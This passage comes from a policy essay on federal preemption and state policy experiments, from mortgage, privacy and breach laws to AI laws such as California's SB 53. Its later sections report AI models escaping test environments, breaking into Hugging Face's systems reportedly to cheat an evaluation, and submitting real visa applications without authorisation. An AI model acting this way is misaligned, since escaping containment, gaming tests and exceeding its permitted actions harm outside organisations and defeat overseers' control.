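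The delay matters a great deal for any plan to learn from policy trials. If the OCC had reviewed its exemption after three years, in February 2007, it would have found more lending, more jobs and fewer missed payments in the places the exemption affected most. Under a three-year sunset clause like the one in the June 2026 House draft, Congress would have judged the policy when its results looked about their best. State legislators who compared results in 2006 would also have been misled, and might have repealed good laws. Researchers did eventually use the differing rules to measure the exemption's effects, but the first careful estimates came out in 2010, after the foreclosures.

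Researchers could do this work only because the preemption was incomplete. If the federal government had exempted every lender in 2004, no independent companies would have remained under state rules to compare with the banks.

### What the state laws cost

Defenders of preemption reply that the state laws made it harder for people with poor credit to borrow, and there is good evidence that they did. Di Maggio and Kermani cite a study by Ho and Pennington-Cross of counties on either side of state borders, which found that stronger restrictions reduced both applications for subprime loans and the number of loans made. Another study, of eight large lenders, also found fewer subprime loans in states with such laws. The 11 percent increase in lending after banks were exempted also implies that the laws had been limiting lending.

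That harmed any family that could have repaid the subprime loan it was refused, but a family that would have lost its home was better off without the loan. Higher prices for borrowers who still got loans would be a clearer sign of harm, but there is little evidence of them. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reported in *Federal Preemption Favors Predatory Lending* (2007) that interest rates on fixed-rate subprime loans were lower in 19 of the states with reforms and not significantly different in eight. The group was campaigning for the laws, but Ho and Pennington-Cross had also found lower rates in regulated states in data from 2004.

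Georgia's experience shows that a state can correct a flawed mortgage law. Its 2002 act made investors who bought certain loans liable for the original lender's violations, without a clear limit. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's said it would not rate securities containing such loans, which threatened to cut off much of the state's mortgage credit. The legislature amended the law in March to fix its worst defect, five months before the OCC exempted National City Bank from it.

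Preemption was also only one cause of the mortgage crisis. Independent companies remained under state law, and their loans defaulted more often than national banks' loans in every category Ding and colleagues examined. California, which they class as a strong-law state, had one of the worst housing crashes in the country. Di Maggio and Kermani estimate that growth in credit supply explains between 17 and 30 percent of the national boom and bust in house prices, but this is not the share due to preemption. The lower figure treats all the growth in subprime lending between 2003 and 2005, about $140 billion, as an increase in supply, including loans in states with no strong law to override.

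Before the 2004 exemption, another federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had exempted federally chartered savings institutions from state lending laws in 1996. Two of the largest, Washington Mutual and IndyMac, failed in 2008. Neither study measures the effect of the 1996 exemption, because it came before most states had passed their laws.

### Warnings from the states

State officials had noticed predatory lending well before 2008, taking complaints from borrowers and suing lenders. Household International, a large consumer lender, agreed to pay up to $484 million in a 2002 settlement with the states. Ameriquest, then one of the biggest subprime lenders, agreed to pay $325 million in 2006 after 49 states accused it of misleading borrowers and inflating their home appraisals. Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York, recalled in *The Washington Post* in February 2008 that all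 fifty state attorneys general had opposed the OCC's exemption.

These warnings came from enforcing existing laws. The OCC's position threatened such warnings too, because the agency claimed that only it could inspect national banks or enforce the law against them. In 2005 Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, asked several national banks for lending records after public data suggested that they were charging Black and Hispanic borrowers more. The OCC and a bankers' association sued, and the lower courts blocked the inquiry. In 2009, two years into the crisis, the Supreme Court partly sided with New York in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association*. The Court held that states may sue national banks under state laws that remain valid, but may not demand the banks' records outside a lawsuit.

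For the exempt banks, mortgage preemption damaged learning both from state experiments with lending rules and from the warnings that state investigations provide. If the OCC had overridden state lending rules but let state officials investigate fraud and discrimination, the country would have kept most of those warnings despite losing some experiments.

### Dodd-Frank and Cantero

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, narrowed the exemption. It ended preemption for national banks' subsidiaries, abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and put federal savings institutions under the same preemption standard as national banks. Under that standard, a state consumer finance law is preempted if it discriminates against national banks, or if it prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers. The OCC must consider state laws case by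 case and support its conclusions with substantial evidence. In principle, it can no longer preempt most of them with a single rule. In 2011 the OCC deleted the broadest wording from its 2004 rule but kept most of the list of subjects on which it considers state law preempted.

Congress also copied from the states. DeBold observes in a paper on predatory lending that the act's mortgage title mostly repeats protections many states already had. The title requires lenders nationwide to check that borrowers can repay. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose rules generally set minimum standards that states can exceed. If a majority of states pass resolutions asking for a new consumer rule, the bureau must propose one, which gives states a formal way to pass on what they have learned.

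The Supreme Court considered what "significantly interferes" means in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on money that homeowners deposit in advance for property taxes and insurance. Bank of America paid no interest, and some customers sued. A federal appeals court ruled for the bank because the law tried to control a federal banking power, and the court held that the size of the burden didn't matter. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. It told lower courts to assess how much a state law interferes in practice by comparing it with the laws in the Court's earlier cases. It did not decide whether New York's law significantly interferes.

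The dispute continued in September 2025, when the federal appeals court in Boston revived a similar suit by Rhode Island homeowners. In December the OCC proposed a formal determination that federal law preempts New York's requirement and comparable laws in other states. Fifteen years after Dodd-Frank, banks and states still could not be sure which state laws applied. A state law on how lenders use AI to judge applicants would probably face the same uncertainty if it were applied to national banks.

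### Breach notification spreads to fifty states

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring businesses to tell people when somebody may have stolen their personal data, and it took effect in July 2003. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals had obtained records from it. At first it notified only about 35,000 Californians, but after officials in other states asked about their own residents, it notified roughly 110,000 more people. California's law had alerted the whole country because the notices became public when people received them. Reports that go only to government officials, as many AI incident reports would, spread less easily.

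Other states soon copied California. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a breach law, and by 2018 all 50 did. Congress never passed a general breach law, so states could vary the details. At least 25 states required notice whenever an unauthorized person had probably obtained the data, while others required it only if harm was likely. The maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida.

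Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated the laws' effect using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. They did not count breaches because companies disclose more of them once a law requires it. According to an earlier draft, they totaled the complaints for each state every six months and compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet adopted one. They expected the laws to reduce identity theft because people who received a notice could freeze their credit or close accounts, and because companies would improve their security to avoid having to send one.

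"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" found that state laws requiring disclosure of data breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Breaches caused up to 35 percent of known identity theft, so the laws reduced identity theft as a whole by at most about 2 percent. Americans lost about $56 billion to identity theft in 2005. If losses were spread evenly across cases, a 2 percent cut would have been worth more than $1 billion a year.

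The estimate is uncertain. According to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, an early version based on data through 2007 found a reduction of only 2 percent. Victims report their own cases, and many do not know how a thief got their data. Companies that notified customers in every state after a breach would also have protected people in states without a law, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

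Later researchers have disagreed about whether the laws work. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* reports no fall in the number or size of breaches, though fuller reporting could hide a real decline. Kesari (2024) compared the effects of different state laws. According to the abstract, which Public Citizen posted, laws that require companies to notify state regulators reduced identity theft reports by about 10 percent, while laws that require notices even for low-risk breaches increased those reports by about 4 percent. Critics of the early laws had predicted something similar, arguing that people who receive too many notices stop paying attention.

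This is real safety learning, and fifty identical laws could not have produced it. But at least 45 states had already passed laws when Romanosky and colleagues published their estimate, so most legislators had copied California without knowing whether its law reduced identity theft. Knowledge about which details matter came even later, and it is useful only if legislatures amend their laws.

### Free credit reports, freezes and spam

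Congress did act on credit reporting. By 2003 seven states, including Colorado, Massachusetts and Vermont, required credit bureaus to give people at least one free credit report a year. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 gave people across the country the right to a free yearly report from each national bureau. It also barred other states from requiring more frequent free reports, but let the seven keep their laws.

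In 1996 Congress preempted state law on several credit-reporting subjects, but only until January 1, 2004. This deadline helped consumer advocates bargain for new protections, because lenders and credit bureaus badly wanted the preemption to continue. Congress made the preemption permanent and added protections against identity theft, several of which states had tried first.

The state laws had shown that credit bureaus could supply free reports and stay in business, much as California had shown carmakers that an emissions device would work. That made the national rule a safe choice, although the state laws had not shown that people with free reports suffer less fraud or get fairer loans. The bar on most states requiring more frequent reports was harder to justify, because nobody had tried the alternatives. In 2020 the three national bureaus began offering free weekly reports, and in 2023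 they made the offer permanent. Weekly reports were evidently affordable by then. An earlier state trial might have revealed when they became affordable, but most states could not run one for 17 years.

States tested credit freezes for longer. A freeze stops a credit bureau from releasing a person's report, which keeps thieves from opening new accounts in that person's name. California introduced freezes in 2003, and the other states followed over the next several years with different fees and conditions. In 2018, after hackers stole the records of more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, Congress made freezes free nationwide and preempted the state rules. By then, fifteen years of state practice had shown that freezes were workable, and the national rule was at least as generous on fees as any state's.

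In September 2003 California passed a law banning unsolicited email advertising without the recipient's consent, starting January 1, 2004. The law would have let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. On December 16 President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send such messages until the recipient objects and gives ordinary recipients no right to sue. The Act overrode state laws on commercial email except where they prohibit falsity or deception, so California's consent rule never took effect.

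Congress had a good argument for a single rule. An email address does not reveal where its owner lives, so an honest business could not easily follow one law for California and another for Nevada. California's ban would probably have governed much of the country's email advertising. But the same argument could have supported a national consent rule, which the European Union had already adopted. Congress chose a weaker rule and told the FTC to report on the results within two years. Because every state had the same rule, the FTC could compare email before and after the act but had no way to test the act against California's alternative.

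California might have learned that its ban was useless, since many spammers hid their identities or worked from abroad. That would also have been worth knowing before Congress made a permanent choice.

### How long each rule had been tried

The cases differ most in how much anybody knew about the state rule when federal law intervened.

| State rule | Trial before federal action | Federal action |
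|---|---|---|
| Limits on predatory mortgages | Less than five years in North Carolina, and less elsewhere | The OCC exempted national banks in 2004 without an equally strict replacement |
| Free credit reports | Several years in some of the seven states | Congress copied the rule and barred most states from going further |
| Consent before commercial email | None | Congress substituted a weaker rule |
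| Credit freezes | About 15 years, eventually across the country | Congress copied the rule, made freezes free and preempted state versions |
| Breach notification | More than 20 years so far | No general federal law |

When Congress copies a rule that states have already tried, it loses only what later trials would have taught. That loss can be small, as it probably was for credit freezes. When Congress removes a state rule before the results are in, it also loses what the current trial would have shown. Reversing the decision later cannot recover those results, because companies and consumers will have adjusted to the new rule in the meantime. The mortgage case also shows that a trial can run for several years and still lead to the wrong conclusion if the harm builds up slowly.

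The FRONTIER Act falls between these cases. Like the credit-report law, it borrows from state law, but California's SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when the sponsors introduced the bill.

### The privacy bills of 2026

Congress is considering the same choice for privacy law in general. Two earlier attempts at a national law failed. The 2022 attempt came closest, winning approval from a House committee by a large bipartisan majority, according to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*. It then stalled, partly because Californians objected that it would override stronger protections in their state.

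The current bill, the SECURE Data Act, would go further in displacing state law. House Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, introduced it on April 21, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026). It would let people see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them, and refuse targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain kinds of automated profiling. A companion bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would cover financial data (Biometric Update, *US lawmakers push national data privacy rules amid state preemption concerns*).

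The main bill would preempt any state law or requirement that "relates to" its provisions. In *The SECURE Data Act*, the law firm Paul, Weiss describes this as a national standard that states could not add to or vary, and warns that it might override many claims under state data-breach statutes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *The SECURE Data Act is Not a Serious Piece of Privacy Legislation* that the bill would end 21 state consumer privacy laws and dozens of narrower ones. It notes that federal laws on medical records and video rentals let states add protections. Because the bill covers profiling, a court might also find that it displaces state rules on automated decisions about people. If so, Congress could remove a good deal of state AI law without mentioning AI in the preemption clause.

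Members of the House committee split along party lines at a June 3 hearing, according to StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). Business groups want one national rule to replace the patchwork of state laws, though the cost of that patchwork is disputed. Their stronger argument is that the SECURE Data Act is modeled on state laws. The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* notes that the bill uses the structure of existing state laws, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* says more than 2,500 state lawmakers from both parties have supported that approach. Ashli Watts, who heads Kentucky's chamber of commerce, told the committee that "the model is proven", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

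The privacy model that states have copied is proven in the sense that legislatures will pass it and companies can live with it, but the number of lawmakers who voted for it is not evidence that it protects people's privacy. California's general privacy law took effect in 2020 and most of the other state privacy laws in 2023 or later, so there has been little time to measure their effects.

In testimony against the SECURE Data Act, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal law (Fitzgerald, 2026). She wants limits on how much data companies may collect, a different approach from giving people rights to refuse particular uses. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, takes this approach by generally restricting companies to the personal data they need to provide what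 a customer asked for. Both models are therefore in use in the country, and the bill would end Maryland's trial soon after it began.

The bill will probably lapse when the current Congress ends, along with the pending AI bills, since LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no action after its referral to committee in April. But a later version is likely to contain a similar clause. Hawaii's consumer protection office objected to the ceiling because it would limit the state legislature's ability to respond to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026). The history of breach notification supports that objection. If Congress had passed a privacy and data security law with an equally broad clause in 2001, California probably could not have required breach notices in 2002, and other states would have had no such law to copy.

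## What state and city AI laws have taught so far

Few American AI laws have yet produced measured results that a government has used. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and academics and state auditors have both checked how well the requirement works. Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. California's reporting law for the most capable models took effect in January 2026, and that summer several companies' models escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems.

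### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. It was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

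The audit is mostly a single calculation. The auditor works out the share of each race and sex that the tool selects, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 125 of 500 Black applicants. The rates are 30 and 25 percent, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.83. Employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The city was relying on publicity, so the law could work only if employers published their results.

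About six months after the law took effect, researchers at Cornell University looked at 391 employers and found audits from only 18 of them, fewer than 5 percent. The count does not show how many employers complied, although PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that only those 18 had. The law applies only to tools that replace human judgment or heavily influence it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that a recruiter's involvement takes its tool outside the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

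The audits that employers did post are not a fair sample either. Most reported ratios that pass the 0.8 test. An employer with a bad result can avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law does not apply, so audits with good results are more likely to appear. Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. If the tool in the example had rejected another 200 Black applicants who had not stated their race, the true rate for Black applicants would be 125 out of 700, or 18 percent, and the ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.60.

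By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some employers had responded to the law by avoiding AI hiring tools altogether. The audits don't show whether this helped applicants, which depends on whether recruiters at those companies discriminate less than the software would have.

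The city's own checks were also unreliable. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how it handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that city officials found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 possible violations among the same 32. The city did little to look for violations itself, and applicants who don't know that software was involved have no reason to complain.

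Two and a half years of Local Law 144 taught a good deal about how to write an audit law. A legislature that borrowed the idea would now know to let officials decide which tools the law covers, and to make them search for violations instead of waiting for complaints. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But the trial has shown almost nothing about whether audits make hiring fairer, because the researchers and auditors counted audits rather than hires.

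The correction also came from a higher government, New York State, which could have preempted Local Law 144 but instead left it in place and checked the city's work.

### Colorado's first AI law

Colorado addressed the same problem with a much more demanding law. The 2024 act covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required both the companies that built these systems and the businesses that used them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A business using such a system had to assess the system's impact every year and after any major change, recording its purpose, the data it used and the risk of discrimination it posed. People the business turned down would have been able to learn why and to appeal.

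The act would also have required a company to tell the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its system had discriminated.

None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, after xAI sued to block the act, they replaced it with SB 26-189, which also covers AI used in important decisions about people.

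Supporters of state experiments can read this as a state correcting its own mistake early. The legislature passed a law with serious problems, heard from the companies that would have to follow it, and changed the law before anyone had paid a fine or withdrawn a useful product. Congress rarely changes course so easily. For example, it has barred more generous state laws on free credit reports for more than twenty years.

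But when Colorado corrected its law, legislators had only predictions from people with a stake in the outcome. Businesses said the duties would cost too much, especially for small companies, and consumer advocates expected them to expose discrimination. The state collected no evidence on either point. By contrast, when Georgia amended its lending law in 2003, legislators knew which clause was doing damage because a rating agency had just refused to rate certain loans.

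The delay also had a drawback. In the earlier worked example, a government that can revise its rule every year expects to gain 86 over a decade. If it spends the first two years arguing and only then tries a rule, it expects to gain 66. Even if the arguing guaranteed a good rule, the government would gain only 80 over the remaining eight years. This result depends on a bad rule doing limited harm and its faults becoming clear within a year. If the faults took as long to appear as those of the 2004 mortgage exemption, arguing first would look much wiser.

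Officials in other states drew lessons from Colorado's law before it had produced any results. In 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas legislators dropped most of the Colorado-style duties from theirs before passing it. They had seen how hard companies would fight such a law. Livermore distinguishes this kind of political information from evidence about a policy's effects.

Colorado showed that a state can abandon an AI law fairly easily, but it learned almost nothing from its 2024 act about whether impact assessments reduce discrimination or what they cost. Supporters of preemption can fairly say that a federal bar on that act would not have deprived the country of any data. The same argument applies to a bar on the act's replacement only if they expect the legislature to withdraw that law early too.

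### How California's incident reports work

California's SB 53 mostly asks companies for information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and commissioned a report from a group of experts, which SB 53 then put partly into practice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the final bill, calls it a "very light-touch approach". Developers of frontier models must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

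- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The threshold is about the same as in the FRONTIER Act.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

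Only the last of these can be a near miss. The others require that somebody has already suffered harm.

A developer that discovers an incident has 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. The report includes the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. If there is an imminent danger, the developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can send reports through the same portal as developers, which Cal OES describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

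Almost nobody else sees the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may share them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters notes that even those copies may omit anything a company calls a trade secret. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary that combines the incidents and names no company. A reader could learn that three models had deceived their developers, but not whether the same company made all three or what safeguards the developers had used.

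A less noticed part of the law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to send Cal OES summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are also confidential, but they could give Cal OES earlier notice than any incident report, because a model can be dangerous long before customers get it.

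New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same basic design as California's law but allow only 72 hours for a report. The RAISE Act originally differed more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident if the action gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, crediting California's law as its basis, and CalMatters reported that legislators would rewrite it in 2026, largely to match California's language.

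That made compliance simpler for companies but reduced what the country could learn. If two definitions had been in force, officials could have compared the events each one covered. They will learn less from the remaining difference in deadlines, because a company that has a report ready for New York after three days has little reason to wait another twelve before sending it to California.

California's SB 53 also bars local regulation of frontier models, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, cannot add its own reporting rule.

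### A break-in that no state rule covered

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Legislators had wanted early warning of this kind of event, but California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

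No one died or was injured, and nothing suggested damage near the $1 billion threshold, which left only the category for deception. Escaping from a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer, and officials would also have had to find that the models' behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. A bolder agency might have argued that the exclusion for tests did not apply, since a security test is not obviously designed to see whether a model will deceive its developer.

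The gap resulted partly from a political bargain. The Assembly committee's analysis lists changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". One of them limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. The same round of changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied against the bill.

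A narrow definition has advantages. Frontier developers run many tests, and models misbehave in some of them. If companies had to report every failed safeguard, a small state office might miss the serious cases among the trivial ones, much as people stop reading breach notices when they receive too many. Requiring an injury also gives companies a clear threshold. But a report that arrives after somebody has died is too late to serve as an early warning. A test for seriousness that does not depend on injury, such as whether a model entered an outside organization's systems without permission, would be nearly as clear.

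Legislators made another late change that may matter as much, removing contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. An outside tester who sees a model break out therefore has less protection under the law than an employee responsible for critical safety risks.

SB 53's duty to report incidents also does little good without a duty to look for them, and no change to the definition would fix that. The 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and developers had not discovered some of theirs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's disclosure, other companies quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In September, Newsom said that AI agents had in some instances gone undetected for months while hacking other companies.

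### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI's proposal addressed both problems. On August 21 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout a model's development. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

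One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the same precautions. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The possible advantage to OpenAI is a reason to look closely at the wording, though a rule can be sound even if it benefits the company proposing it.

The wording was too narrow. OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face break-in well, but not the incident Anthropic disclosed in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found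 the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems, so Anthropic would probably have had nothing to report under OpenAI's wording.

Within two months of OpenAI's request, a definition drafted around one incident had failed to cover another. SB 1047's list of reportable incidents was broader. It included a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one. Even SB 1047's wording might not have covered the visa forms, because it is hard to show that a few unprocessed applications made a catastrophe more likely. If officials want reports of harmless failures that reveal a worrying tendency,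 they will need a category that does not require a link to catastrophe.

### California starts to revise its law

California's government moved fairly quickly. In September Newsom signed one bill setting up a framework for organizations that verify AI systems' safety and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. On September 18 he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave officials until November 16 to report on possible changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked them to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. He also asked them to consider stationing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that this revived parts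 of the bill he had vetoed. An earlier draft of SB 53 contained a milder version of the kill switch idea, under which developers would have disclosed whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety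 Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Even so, the old definition may survive for some time. A California law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the break-in, unless two thirds of each chamber approved it as an urgent measure. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition that failed, "critical safety incident".

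A state that needs eighteen months to correct a definition is still probably faster than Congress. If Congress had made California's original definition a permanent national ceiling before July 2026, Newsom's officials could have recommended changes, but only Congress could have made them.

California learned from having its law in force, because a single event showed that the definition missed a serious loss of control. But a national law with the same wording would have revealed the same gap. The advantage of state laws is that several legislatures can respond, and one of them may already have written the definition differently. New York gave up some of that second advantage when it drew on California's wording.

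The most thorough assessment so far, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 mainly as a way of collecting evidence. It says that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to manage their risks while requiring them to disclose enough for the government to check. The review says that California's experience can supply real-world evidence for federal policy, and that the state must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

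The reviewers are not entirely independent. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at Cal OES, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These ties make their view that the law is a "critical first step" somewhat less persuasive. Their call for better incident reporting carries more weight, because they are acknowledging a weakness in a design that some of them helped create.

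### What the public learned, and from whom

Most of what outsiders learned about the incidents of 2026 came from companies that chose to disclose them. Outsiders learned more from SB 53 about how developers say they manage risk than about the incidents.

| What happened | How outsiders found out | What SB 53 required |
|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI announced it | No report, according to state officials |
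| Models at Anthropic and Meta broke out of their tests | The companies announced it days later | No report, according to press accounts |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications | Anthropic told the government and published an account | Probably no report, since nobody was hurt |
| Large developers adopted plans for managing catastrophic risk | The developers published them | Publication, and compliance with the plan |
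| Developers assessed the risks of models they use internally | The public sees nothing | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Any incident that met the law's definition | The public will see a combined summary from January 2027 | A confidential report within 15 days |

Mandatory publication has already given outsiders something to check. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing its latest models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation may be wrong. But SB 53 makes large developers liable for penalties if they fail to follow their own published frameworks, so a watchdog can now accuse a company of breaking the law rather than only a promise. AEI calls mandated transparency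 "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and this case supports that view better than the incident reports do.

The disclosures in the table are weak evidence that voluntary reporting works well enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came forward without a state law compelling them. But OpenAI's models had broken into another company, which could have announced the break-in itself, and Anthropic and Meta came forward when the subject was already in the news. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that companies now decide how, when and what to report. A developer whose model damaged nothing outside its own network would face much less pressure to tell anyone.

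Voluntary accounts can also leave out what other developers most need to know. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, says the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in produced concrete lessons but was too limited to answer some important questions. It adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. None of those disclosures depended on a mandatory state report. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation either.

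The federal government also responded, without waiting for a statute. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and soon afterward it put a Defense Department official in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Early warning could therefore come from the federal government as well as the states. The federal reporting process is still only a plan, but if it works, losing the state reports would do less harm than their supporters suppose.

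The three states' laws and the House bills built on them all use the same computing threshold, so none would require reports about smaller models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes tactics as it spreads.

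The first summary from Cal OES, due January 1, 2027, will be the earliest official count of critical safety incidents under any of the three laws. The governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Cal OES could accurately omit all of them under the current definition of a critical safety incident.

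## What a single rule saves and what it risks

In 1958 Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency after a series of fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft, which had been flying under separate rules. The rules were dangerous because they differed, so adopting a single set was a safety measure. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who recount the episode, think central rules work best where companies sell much the same product across the country and the cost per customer falls as sales grow. Developers of large AI models fit that description. They spend heavily on research and data centers before they have any customers, then serve each additional one cheaply and build many products on the same model. They would lose some of that advantage if they had to build the model differently for every state.

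### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

A company can handle most differences between state rules with one procedure. If one state requires a report within 15 days and another within three, a company that reports to both within three days obeys both laws, though meeting the strictest rule may be expensive.

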